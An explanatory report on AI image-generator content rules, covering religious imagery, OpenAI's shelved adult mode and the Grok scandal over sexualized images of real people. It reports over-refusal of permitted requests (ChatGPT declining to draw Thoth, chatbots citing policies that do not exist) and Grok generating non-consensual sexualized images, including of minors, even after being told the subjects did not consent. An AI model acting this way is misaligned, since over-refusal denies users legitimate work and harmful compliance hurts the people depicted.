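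Despite their different tones, the order and Raghavan agree that Google deliberately chose variety and failed to limit it. They disagree about whether the aim was wrong or only its execution. Images of the Founding Fathers can't settle that, because almost everyone agrees about how to draw them. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but for a prompt like "a doctor", no historical record provides the right answer, and any mix of men and women reflects somebody's judgment.

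The order's more practical provision bars companies from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. Companies can comply by publishing the model's instructions or specifications. If Gemini had displayed the words it was adding to prompts, users could have deleted them, and its images of the Founding Fathers might have been a minor bug. But the order applies to language models that the government buys, and leaves it to later guidance whether agencies should apply the same principles to other kinds of AI model.

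### Religious figures and religious satire

OpenAI's September 2026 system card has a category of safety tests labeled "Other". According to a footnote, the category covers subjects that "should be protected against", including "religious figures" and "religious satire", as well as compromising fake pictures of real people and attempts to trick the model. OpenAI gives no reason in the card for including religion, and its April 2026 card mentioned neither religious figures nor religious satire.

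ChatGPT had been refusing some religious pictures for much longer. The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* reported that in August 2024 it rejected a request for the prophet Muhammad holding a bomb, citing terms of service against disrespect to religious figures. In March 2025, the day after OpenAI launched its more permissive image model, Fudzilla's *ChatGPT hamstrung by hypersensitive terms and conditions* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had refused to draw Thoth, the ibis-headed god of ancient Egypt, in case it offended modern worshippers. This was one user's experience and probably an over-refusal, since many museums display pictures of Thoth, but it shows how broadly a vague idea of respect can be applied.

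OpenAI probably doesn't mean to stop a church from making a Christmas card with Jesus on it, though the footnote would if read literally. The company wrote the test prompts to provoke prohibited images, and about three-quarters of those in the "Other" category still led to an acceptable picture. But the category covers so many subjects that this figure doesn't show what OpenAI considers an unacceptable picture of Jesus.

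The entry on satire is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's other rules. The company cited satire as a reason for allowing pictures of living politicians, who can be hurt by them in a way that a god or a prophet who died fourteen centuries ago can't. A caricature of the current pope falls under both rules, since he is a public figure and a religious one, and the card doesn't explain which rule takes precedence.

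Jang's essay doesn't supply the missing reason, because she wanted to prevent real-world harm, and offense at a religious joke looks more like discomfort. The best argument for treating it as harm is that some people have responded to such pictures with violence. In 2015, gunmen killed twelve people in an attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, a French magazine that had published cartoons of Muhammad. A company could reasonably want to avoid provoking another attack. But if companies decide what a model draws based on the threat of violence, the religions with the most violent believers get the most protection. OpenAI's footnote at least doesn't single out one faith.

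Grok's behavior has changed more visibly. In 2024 it drew the picture of Muhammad with a bomb that ChatGPT refused to make. Al Bawaba's *Laura Loomer asks Grok to generate AI image of Prophet Muhammad* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Grok refused to draw him at all when Loomer, a right-wing American activist, asked it to. Grok replied that such pictures were deeply offensive to most of the world's Muslims, regardless of style, historical context or intention. Loomer objected that she lived in the United States and asked why Grok should worry about offending Muslims there.

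Grok's reply isn't a policy statement from xAI, and chatbots often give unreliable accounts of their own rules. If xAI did have such a rule, it would be a blanket refusal like the one OpenAI rejected for swastikas. An art history teacher could have as good a reason to ask for a picture of Muhammad as the teacher who needs a picture of a Nazi rally, since Muslim artists painted him in Persian and Ottoman manuscripts. But many Muslims object to any depiction of him, however respectful, whereas few people object to a swastika in a textbook. A rule that allowed only respectful pictures would therefore satisfy neither Loomer nor the believers mentioned in Grok's reply.

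### Free expression, restraint and national laws

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who work on free expression, have made a more careful version of Loomer's objection. They compared the policies of six chatbots with international human rights law and found their bans on hate speech vague and extremely broad. They pointed out that this law protects speech less than the US First Amendment does, so the companies fell short of the standard that was easier to meet. *That Violates My Policies* (2025), a later report from their organization, The Future of Free Speech, found that some models had become more open by April 2025. This research concerned chatbots in general, but vague image rules cause the same problem. A user who reads that OpenAI protects against "religious satire" can't tell whether a cartoon about a greedy television preacher is allowed.

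Now that people make billions of images a week, a company's taste can affect which jokes and symbols they see, particularly if its competitors have similar rules. Human rights law mainly restrains governments, and a company that declines to draw a cartoon hasn't silenced the user, who can still draw it by hand, but this defense was stronger when image generators were a novelty.

The same scale is also an argument for restraint. People no longer need to know how to draw to make a hateful cartoon, because they can describe it in a sentence. The ADL tested four video generators with 50 antisemitic, extremist or otherwise hateful prompts, and the tools produced videos at least 40 percent of the time. Sora 2 performed best, refusing 60 percent of the prompts. Many such pictures show no identifiable person, but a Jewish family that keeps seeing them online is still a target. Religious believers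 can make a similar argument about mockery, though it is weaker when the joke is about a doctrine or an institution rather than the people who follow it.

Conflicting national laws complicate these decisions. Germany bans the public display of Nazi symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as art, teaching and research, much like those in OpenAI's rule. Pakistan's law allows the death penalty for insulting Muhammad. A company that operates in many countries can use geoblocking to follow each law only where it applies, or adopt the strictest rule everywhere.

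The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, has found signs that local restrictions influence AI models. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to create a flyer for protests against the king of Thailand, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Other models cited general policies against criticizing named world leaders, but as far as the board could tell, those policies didn't exist. The board's *An Export We Don't Want* warns that models could spread the speech restrictions of repressive governments to countries where the law protects speech. It asks companies to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer.

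When a company applies one country's law worldwide, the law's exceptions determine how restrictive it is. Under the German rule, the neo-Nazi party couldn't generate its poster, but the history teacher and the set designer could probably still get their pictures. A blasphemy law would allow much less, because such laws often punish exactly what the cartoonist is trying to do.

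## Why do companies disagree about sexual content for adults?

A sexual picture of an invented adult shows no real person who could object to it, and in many countries adults may legally make and view one. Companies still treat such pictures differently. In 2025, OpenAI tried to block them in ChatGPT, while xAI gave Grok users a mode for making sexualized content. Stability AI banned sexually explicit content in its terms of use, although its first model had made it easy to generate pornography.

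Companies disagree mostly about the side effects of allowing sexual content, rather than about sexual morals. A teenager may get past an age check, or a lonely user may grow too attached to a chatbot. A system that can generate nude images of invented women can usually generate them of real women too. How much these risks matter to a company depends partly on its other products and its customers.

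### The rules at OpenAI, xAI and Stability AI

In its March 2025 system card, OpenAI said it aimed to prevent "erotic or sexually exploitative imagery" in ChatGPT. The card listed no exception for art or education.

The Model Spec's written rules are more permissive. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to generate erotica except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". The rule covers pictures and sound as well as text. Only sexual content involving minors is prohibited in every context.

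OpenAI's exception for art doesn't allow explicit sexual content just because it appears in a story. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write something suggestive and leave out the explicit details. A nude study for a life-drawing class would presumably count as art, but OpenAI gives no example of a picture, so illustrators have to guess which images qualify.

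OpenAI placed the erotica rule at the "system" level. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), this level ranks above developers and users but below "root", the highest level. Therefore, neither a novelist nor a company that builds an app for novelists can switch the rule off. OpenAI could relax it for a particular group, such as verified adults, without changing the root-level ban on sexual content involving minors.

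OpenAI's usage policies are looser still. The version that took effect in November 2026 prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and exposing minors to sexual content, but has no rule against erotica for adults. A user who receives an erotic picture of an invented couple has therefore not clearly broken a rule, unless they tricked a filter to get it. One frustrated user complained about the mismatch in a forum thread titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* and asked for an age-verified adult mode.

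A broad ban is generally easier to enforce than a rule with many exceptions, and OpenAI's tests fit this pattern. On prompts from outside attackers, the March 2025 system let through about 2 percent of violations involving erotic images and refused about 12 percent of allowed requests. For violent, abusive and hateful images, where OpenAI allowed much more, both error rates were roughly twice as high. But the two sets of prompts may not have been equally difficult.

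By September 2026, sexual content stood out among the categories that OpenAI tested. Of the prompts meant to provoke violent or gory images, 83 percent ended in an acceptable picture, compared with 10 percent of the sexual prompts. The system blocked another 89 percent of the sexual prompts, and about 0.5 percent produced a prohibited image that a user would have seen. A model can make a battle scene acceptable by leaving out the blood, and it can tone down a sexual request in the same way, as the story on the train shows, but when the sexual request is for a picture, ChatGPT usually shows the user nothing.

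xAI went in the other direction in August 2025, when it added a "spicy" mode to Grok Imagine, its tool for making pictures and short videos. The mode could produce partial nudity. Musk had also introduced an animated character that flirts with paying subscribers, as O'Brien reported in *Dating chatbot expert* (2025). At xAI, sexual content was a selling point. The company's worst trouble came later and involved real people, whom users made Grok undress.

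Stability AI started out permissive and became stricter. According to O'Brien, Stable Diffusion was popular early on partly because it could easily generate customized pornography. The company filtered such images out of its training data for version 2.0, and its 2025 terms ban sexually explicit content. This kind of ban works best on businesses that could lose a contract, and does little to stop hobbyists who already have a copy of the model.

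People can also train an open-weight (downloadable) model like Stable Diffusion on pictures they choose and share the result. OpenAI's ban therefore affects who supplies erotic images much more than whether they exist.

Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, argued that regulators should let many AI tools develop so that people can pick the ones that fit their values. This works better for fictional erotica than for deepfakes, because with erotica the person who chooses the tool is usually the one who sees the picture. It doesn't help parents whose children find a permissive tool.

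### OpenAI's "adult mode"

OpenAI had considered allowing erotica well before Altman promised it. After the company published its first Model Spec in May 2024, Jang told NPR, in an interview carried by LAist, that sexuality and nudity mattered to some users' creative work. She said OpenAI would explore this "in an age-appropriate context". OpenAI said many users and developers supported the idea, and The Decoder reported that by February 2025 the company was planning what it called a "grown-up mode".

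In August 2025, Altman was still presenting OpenAI's lack of sexual products as a sign of restraint. He said on a podcast that the company could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goals, and gave a "sex bot avatar" as his example (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

Two months later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had restricted the chatbot out of concern for users' mental health. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he acknowledged that the restrictions had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". The company now wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

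Critics of the plan included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the new rule to the age limits on R-rated films and said the company would still not allow content that harmed others.

The announcement also surprised OpenAI's employees, whom Altman had not warned, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. He posted it hours after OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' well-being.

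The council discussed the plan in January 2026, and all eight members opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

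The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, OpenAI postponed it again, this time without a new date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson saying the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

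On March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the reasons. Some employees didn't see how erotica served the company's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

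OpenAI had not revived the plan by September 2026. That month, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that the plan had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)). OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but its release notes listed no change to the rule on erotica for adults. Both revisions added guidance on teenagers. In December, for example, OpenAI instructed models to refuse immersive sexual roleplay with users aged 13 to 17.

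### Were images part of the plan?

OpenAI discussed images early on but left them out of the product it prepared to launch. In 2024, Jang suggested that the principle might extend to images and videos, as long as they weren't abusive or illegal. The October 2025 Model Spec mentioned the "grown-up mode" in a note under the erotica rule, which covers visual content, so readers could reasonably have expected pictures. Zilan Qian, a researcher at Oxford's China Policy Lab, told O'Brien that month that she expected sexual content in "voice, text, visual" form if OpenAI continued in this direction.

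By March 2026, OpenAI had ruled out pictures, sound and video for the launch of its adult mode. Its spokesperson described the feature as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Futurism said the limit was meant to keep non-consensual sexual images off the platform. A written sex scene about a former partner can also be cruel, but readers won't mistake it for a photograph.

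OpenAI's advisers were mainly worried about emotional dependence, which is much more likely to come from months of intimate conversation than from a picture of an invented stranger. OpenAI still planned to allow erotica in conversations while keeping its ban on sexual pictures. The ban makes sense if OpenAI doubts that its filters can reliably tell fictional people from real ones. It would be harder to justify if the filters could do so.

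### Adult freedom and emotional dependence

Altman's comparison with R-rated films is somewhat persuasive. Adults can buy erotic novels and watch explicit films, so a company that won't help them write or draw a similar scene needs a reason beyond distaste. An illustrator working on a graphic novel for adults has a legitimate use for a bedroom scene, and a company that blocks it is treating her like a child.

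But unlike a film, which is the same for every viewer and which a ratings board can see before it opens, a chatbot writes a new scene for each user and can adjust it to whatever kept that user interested. Qian worried about the effect on real relationships when a product that is always available and already tends to flatter its users also offers sex. According to The Decoder, OpenAI employees raised similar concerns, including compulsive use and a drift toward more extreme material.

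There is some evidence that many people form attachments to chatbots. Qian counted about 29 million active users of chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding. In a September 2025 survey of 1,012 US adults by Vantage Point Counseling Services, nearly a third reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That share seems very high, and "intimate" could mean anything from a love affair to a talk about a divorce. Neither figure shows that these attachments are harmful or that explicit content makes them worse.

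The deaths that alarmed the advisers are also ambiguous evidence. They happened while OpenAI largely banned erotica, so the ban is evidently not enough to protect vulnerable users from dangerous attachments. But the advisers could still be right to fear that sex would strengthen a bond that was already dangerous for some people. OpenAI was sensible to study the question, though it would have been more sensible to do so before Altman announced a launch date.

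Some critics think OpenAI already gives adults too little protection. In August 2026, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with tighter limits on explicit sexual content and other risky subjects. Elgan (2026) argued in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that OpenAI had shown it could switch off harmful features and was choosing to leave them on for adults. This assumes that a restriction good for a 14-year-old is also good for a 40-year-old, which contradicts Altman's principle. Elgan's point is stronger for features that adults never asked for, such as a chatbot suggesting it has feelings for them, than for erotica that an adult has requested.

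### Guessing a user's age

A company that allows sexual content only for adults needs to know which users are adults. OpenAI relied on age prediction, in which software estimates a user's age instead of checking an identity document. At one point, the system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. OpenAI had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so about 12 million of them would have been classified as adults. Many of them would presumably have looked for erotica.

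OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Cinemas have never kept every teenager out of R-rated films either, but a cinema that let in one child in eight would have trouble keeping the public's confidence. OpenAI's system also has to screen 100 million children a week, far more than any cinema does.

The company could reduce this error by treating every user whose age is in doubt as a teenager, but more adults would then lose access to things they are entitled to see. Tom's Guide reported that some adults were already complaining about this after OpenAI began rolling out age prediction worldwide in January 2026. Checking identity documents would probably be more accurate, but adults would have to give their legal names to a company that also holds their sexual conversations. Many would reasonably refuse,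 particularly in countries where their sexuality is illegal.

Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough" and expected the attempt to damage its reputation with parents and schools (Roytburg (2025), *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). That damage would matter much more to OpenAI than to a specialist erotica site, which has no school customers to lose. A parent who hears that ChatGPT writes sex scenes may forbid their child to use it for homework, even if the age check works on that child.

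Later testing of OpenAI's protections for teenagers gives some support to Cuban's doubts. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the children's media group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and found that the promised guardrails weren't working properly. An adult mode would make such failures more serious, because a teenager whom the software mistook for an adult would get explicit material on request.

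### Training a model to do what it learned to avoid

OpenAI's engineers also found it harder than expected to make its models produce explicit material reliably, partly because the company had trained them to avoid sexual content. When the engineers used datasets that included sexual content, the models also generated scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of non-consensual sex and child abuse.

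The likely reason is that a model learns from many examples to avoid a broad area of related subjects, rather than storing "no erotica" as a separate instruction that engineers can delete. OpenAI's image model came to refuse harmless requests about body weight in much the same way. Training that reverses the habit can be just as broad. Unlike a human writer, a model that becomes willing to write a love scene might also become more likely to write about incest, because it had learned to avoid both together.

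This is a good reason to delay but a weak argument for a permanent ban, because better data and filters might solve the problem. A company that had planned for adult content from the start might have had less of a problem to begin with. The argument also doesn't apply equally to every medium. With an image generator, a company can leave nudes out of the training data, as Stability AI did.

Leaving nudes out of the training data has a downside even for people who never want erotica. Justin Maier, the chief executive of Civitai, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, told O'Brien that training on "mature themes" had made models better at human anatomy. Art students also draw nudes to learn anatomy. Stability AI's experience with version 2.0 partly supports Maier's claim, because its strict filter made it harder to generate people. A company could train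 a model on nudes and still refuse to produce erotica, but it would then depend on filters to block erotica that the model could make.

### Revenue and the card companies

People around OpenAI disagreed about how much money erotica would bring in, which partly determines whether it is worth these risks. Qian thought it would bring "quick money" to a company that wasn't earning much from subscriptions. Altman had suggested that it would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. The investors who spoke of a small upside may have been comparing it with revenue from business customers, whom a scandal could drive away. Erotica could make much more financial sense for a company with fewer such customers.

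Civitai was early to allow mature content. Maier called this "an intentional choice" and said there had been a lot of interest in it. The site tried to let users decide what they saw, with filters for those who wanted to avoid sexual images. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in OpenAI.

Civitai also attracted abuse, including fake sexual images of celebrities. In 2025, it blocked users from making deepfakes of real people. O'Brien reports that it acted under increasing pressure, including from credit card processors and a new US law against non-consensual images. Engagement on the site then dropped.

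Card processors have this power because a website can't easily take card payments without one. If a processor drops a site, the site may lose most of its income within days, even if everything it hosts is legal. A processor can do this without proving that a picture harmed anyone, if it decides that the site's fees aren't worth the legal trouble or bad publicity. The fees from a small site often aren't.

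The Civitai case confirms that card processors can influence a site's rules, but the new law also put pressure on the site to make the change, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. The change also concerned real people, not fictional ones, though payment companies have affected fictional material elsewhere. In July 2025, the game store itch.io hid its adult games from search results because of pressure over payments.

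There is no similar evidence for OpenAI. The Next Web's account of the adult mode's collapse covers staff, advisers and investors but doesn't mention card companies. OpenAI also has far more bargaining power than Civitai, because a processor that dropped OpenAI would lose fees from a very large number of ordinary subscriptions. A small site that specializes in legal erotica doesn't have that power, although it may have fewer child users than ChatGPT.

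## What happened when Grok let users undress real people?

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, Elon Musk's social network. One post drew more than 45 million views before X took it down. 404 Media traced the images to a group on the messaging app Telegram whose members were using Microsoft's image tool, Designer. Microsoft said it could not confirm that the images on X came from Designer, but it strengthened the tool's prompt filters.

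In that case, one company ran the image tool and another ran the network where the images spread. Two years later, when X users began asking Grok to undress women, Musk controlled both the tool and the network.

### From image editor to paywall

xAI had offered its "spicy" mode since August 2025, but the scandal grew out of a more ordinary feature. In December 2025, the company gave all X users tools for generating and editing images, according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for a change. Grok then posted the altered picture in public, so a woman's followers could see it before she did.

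AI Forensics, a European research group, reported in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that requests to put women in bikinis grew during December. On December 31, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until January 8, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

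Some of the women were actresses or influencers, but others seemed to be ordinary users. "I didn't give you my permission," one wrote on January 5, asking that a sexualized picture of herself be deleted immediately. The next day, X's head of product announced that a surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and other news may explain part of the surge.

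On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image functions on X to paying subscribers. Subscribers provide card details, so in theory the company could identify those who misused the tool. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder said people could easily give false details or use temporary payment methods (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said users had made explicit images from her photographs, and that many of those users were already paying subscribers. The British government called the change "insulting" to victims and said it merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

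The paywall reduced the number of images considerably. Verified users, who generally pay for that status, had made 22 percent of the images before the change, according to AI Forensics. If they had continued at the same rate, the paywall would have stopped nearly four-fifths of the images. It limited who could request these pictures, but Grok would still make them for paying users.

Governments weren't satisfied. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia followed a day later. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened another on January 14.

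### What the January 14 limits covered

Later that day, X's safety team announced two more limits, one on editing photographs and one on generating new pictures. Kapoor (2026) quotes both in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

X said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". This was a hard rule that applied to all users in every country, including subscribers. But X named only the Grok account, which answers people publicly on X.

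The limit on generating new pictures covered more products but fewer countries. X said that, for both the Grok account and the Grok chatbot inside X, it would geoblock pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

Neither limit applied to Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found a week later that users could still make sexual content in private. Restricting the most public version of the tool probably reduced the humiliation of women whose altered photographs had appeared under their own posts, but it didn't help a woman whose former partner made the picture on the website and sent it to her colleagues.

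Because X tied the second limit to local law, it also implied that a user could generate a picture of a real person in underwear wherever the law allowed it, even without that person's consent. Geoblocking depends on where the user is, not where the person pictured is, so a user in a country with no law against such pictures could make one of a woman in London, where her friends could see it online.

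Following local law makes more sense for political satire than for sexualized images of real people. People in different countries can reasonably want different rules on political jokes, and geoblocking avoids the problem with Midjourney's ban on satire of Xi Jinping, which let one country's politics decide what users everywhere could generate. But a woman has much the same interest in not appearing in a stranger's sexual fantasy wherever he lives. The company also has to work out where such pictures are illegal, which is difficult because many laws on intimate images don't clearly cover bikinis.

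The worldwide limit on editing probably mattered most to private people, because users generally need a photograph to depict someone who isn't famous. Celebrities probably depended more on the geoblock. X didn't give this difference as its reason for the two limits, and a famous actress has as much reason as anyone to object to a sexual fake.

On the same day, Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow topless nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films. He called this "the de facto standard in America" and said the rule would vary elsewhere with the law. Popular AI (2026) reproduces his post in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. So the rules for both real and invented people depended partly on where the user was.

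It is unclear how quickly the limit on editing took effect. The Washington Times (2026) mentioned multiple reports on January 15 that the limit wasn't working yet. A week later, Grok was largely ignoring requests for bikinis, though it still made some similar pictures. In AI Forensics' data, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. X had probably changed its safeguards before announcing anything, although the publicity may also have changed what users asked for.

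### How many images did Grok make?

Researchers and journalists produced four main estimates, using different definitions and covering different days.

Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 of Grok's images for AI Forensics's *Grok Unleashed* and used a Google model to describe them. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined everything the Grok account posted in one 24-hour period, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

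| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour, or 85% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% of images, or about 3 million |
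| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7, extended to nine days | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% of images, or 1.8 million |

Bouchaud's figures show roughly what people used Grok for as the surge began, but they can't be used to estimate a total because the collection was neither exhaustive nor random. Oh's count best shows the pace, but she measured a single day near the height of the craze, so multiplying her figure by several weeks would exaggerate the total. Over the period she measured, the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, though this comparison wouldn't include undressing apps that people use privately.

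The Center's sample was large and random, so chance alone would move its 65 percent by less than one percentage point. The result depends far more on the Center's definition, which covered anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The newspaper used a narrower, deliberately conservative definition that left out men and children, so the two totals are compatible. For women alone, 1.8 million is the safer number.

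The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on fewer images. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, or about one in 200, and extrapolated to a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. According to Red Hot Cyber, the researchers used an OpenAI model to classify the images, then checked by hand all the images showing children.

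Bouchaud found that 2 percent of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of those images weren't sexual. Bouchaud checked them manually and found 30 that showed girls or young women, some of them very young, in minimal clothing. That is a much smaller share than 2 percent, though still appalling for a mainstream product.

None of the four estimates measured consent. Classifying a picture doesn't show whether the person in it asked for the image, and Musk's own bikini picture would presumably count as sexualized under the Center's definition. Bouchaud provides the best indirect evidence. About 95 percent of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all requests to Grok, including ordinary questions, so they don't give the share of non-consensual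 images, but they make it very unlikely that most people were undressing themselves.

### Users or designers?

Musk blamed users from the start. On January 3, he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI's terms of service also make users responsible for what they generate.

The company later took this argument to court. In July 2026, it sued a South Carolina man who had been facing charges of sexually exploiting minors, alleging that he used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026) reported that the company based its claim on its terms of service. In August, it sued an Arkansas photographer, accusing him of using Grok to make sexual images from his photographs of young clients. According to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming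 Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026), the company argued that he bore full legal responsibility.

People who make such images deserve punishment, however easy the software makes it, and they can sometimes be found. *Grok'd*, a report by the British research group CIR, says that a few prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse, and that the group found at least partial location data for 20 of the worst offenders. But the company may also be at fault, just as a car maker can be liable for bad brakes even if the driver was speeding.

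AI Forensics argued that xAI should have foreseen the abuse, because users didn't need to get around any safeguard. They typed simple requests and Grok complied. The design made the harm worse, because Grok worked directly on photographs already on X, posted the results publicly by default and could reach hundreds of millions of people. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said older undressing tools had never been so widely distributed or so easy to use.

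CIR added that people had abused ChatGPT and Google's image model, Nano Banana, far less visibly, which suggested that even basic safeguards help. This comparison is reasonable but favors xAI's competitors, because ChatGPT doesn't post its pictures on a public network where researchers can count them. The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* noted that people could use other companies' generators for the same purpose. Grok's public replies partly explain why the abuse was so visible, but not why Grok made the pictures when asked.

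Musk's conduct weakens his case against users. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) says that he had "played into and promoted" the trend. His bikini picture was of himself and therefore consensual, but it advertised the same function other people were using on strangers.

In a statement on November 23, the company wrote that people who tried to make this material were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had promptly tightened its protections and that classifiers now screened every prompt and finished image. Some users may have been trying to get around safeguards after January, but in the first weeks a plain request was enough. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sexualized pictures of people after users had told it explicitly that the subjects did not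 consent, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026).

### Regulators and private lawsuits

Some governments tried to punish indecent images, but Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, focused on consent. In January, he opened an investigation into whether the companies had obtained "valid consent" to use people's personal information in deepfakes (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation*, 2026). On June 11, he concluded that Grok's deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law (BNN Bloomberg, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026).

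A test based on consent avoids much of the argument about bikinis, because a company can lack permission to use a woman's photograph whether the result shows her naked or in swimwear. The test also puts the duty on the company that processes the photograph, which makes it harder for the company to shift all of the responsibility to the user.

The same week, WIRED reported that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit sexual deepfakes of prominent women, months after xAI had promised to do better. The company removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). A picture still online in June may date from before the January limits, so its presence doesn't prove that Grok would still make it. But a company that screens every new picture could also search its own servers for old ones, and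 it should do so without relying on reporters to find them.

By then, xAI also faced lawsuits. Baltimore had sued in March, arguing that the company broke the city's consumer protection law by promoting Grok as a safe everyday assistant (Insurance Journal (2026)). In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato sued after users made sexualized images of her. The company replied that obviously fictitious AI content can't breach someone's right to privacy. This is a weak defense of a realistic picture made from a real woman's photograph, because viewers may not realize it is fake, and she can feel humiliated even if they do.

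*Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes three American cases. A Wisconsin woman alleges that someone used Grok to make sexual images of her from a photograph taken when she was 14, and a group in Tennessee is suing over fake nude images based on school photographs. In a class action, a California woman alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse as a small child. xAI has denied responsibility in all three cases, saying that users generated the images. This doesn't address the claim about training, because users don't choose the training data.

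In August, Economía Digital reported that SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, had set aside more than $350 million for litigation involving X and Grok (*Musk provisiona 354 millones en SpaceX por litigios con X y Grok*, 2026). SpaceX said it would defend itself vigorously. It evidently expected the disputes to be expensive, though the reserve is an accounting estimate, not an admission of guilt, and covers more than the undressing cases.

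### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue SpaceX over the images. The company had warned investors in October that Virginia was considering a lawsuit, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). No court has yet tested the states' allegations.

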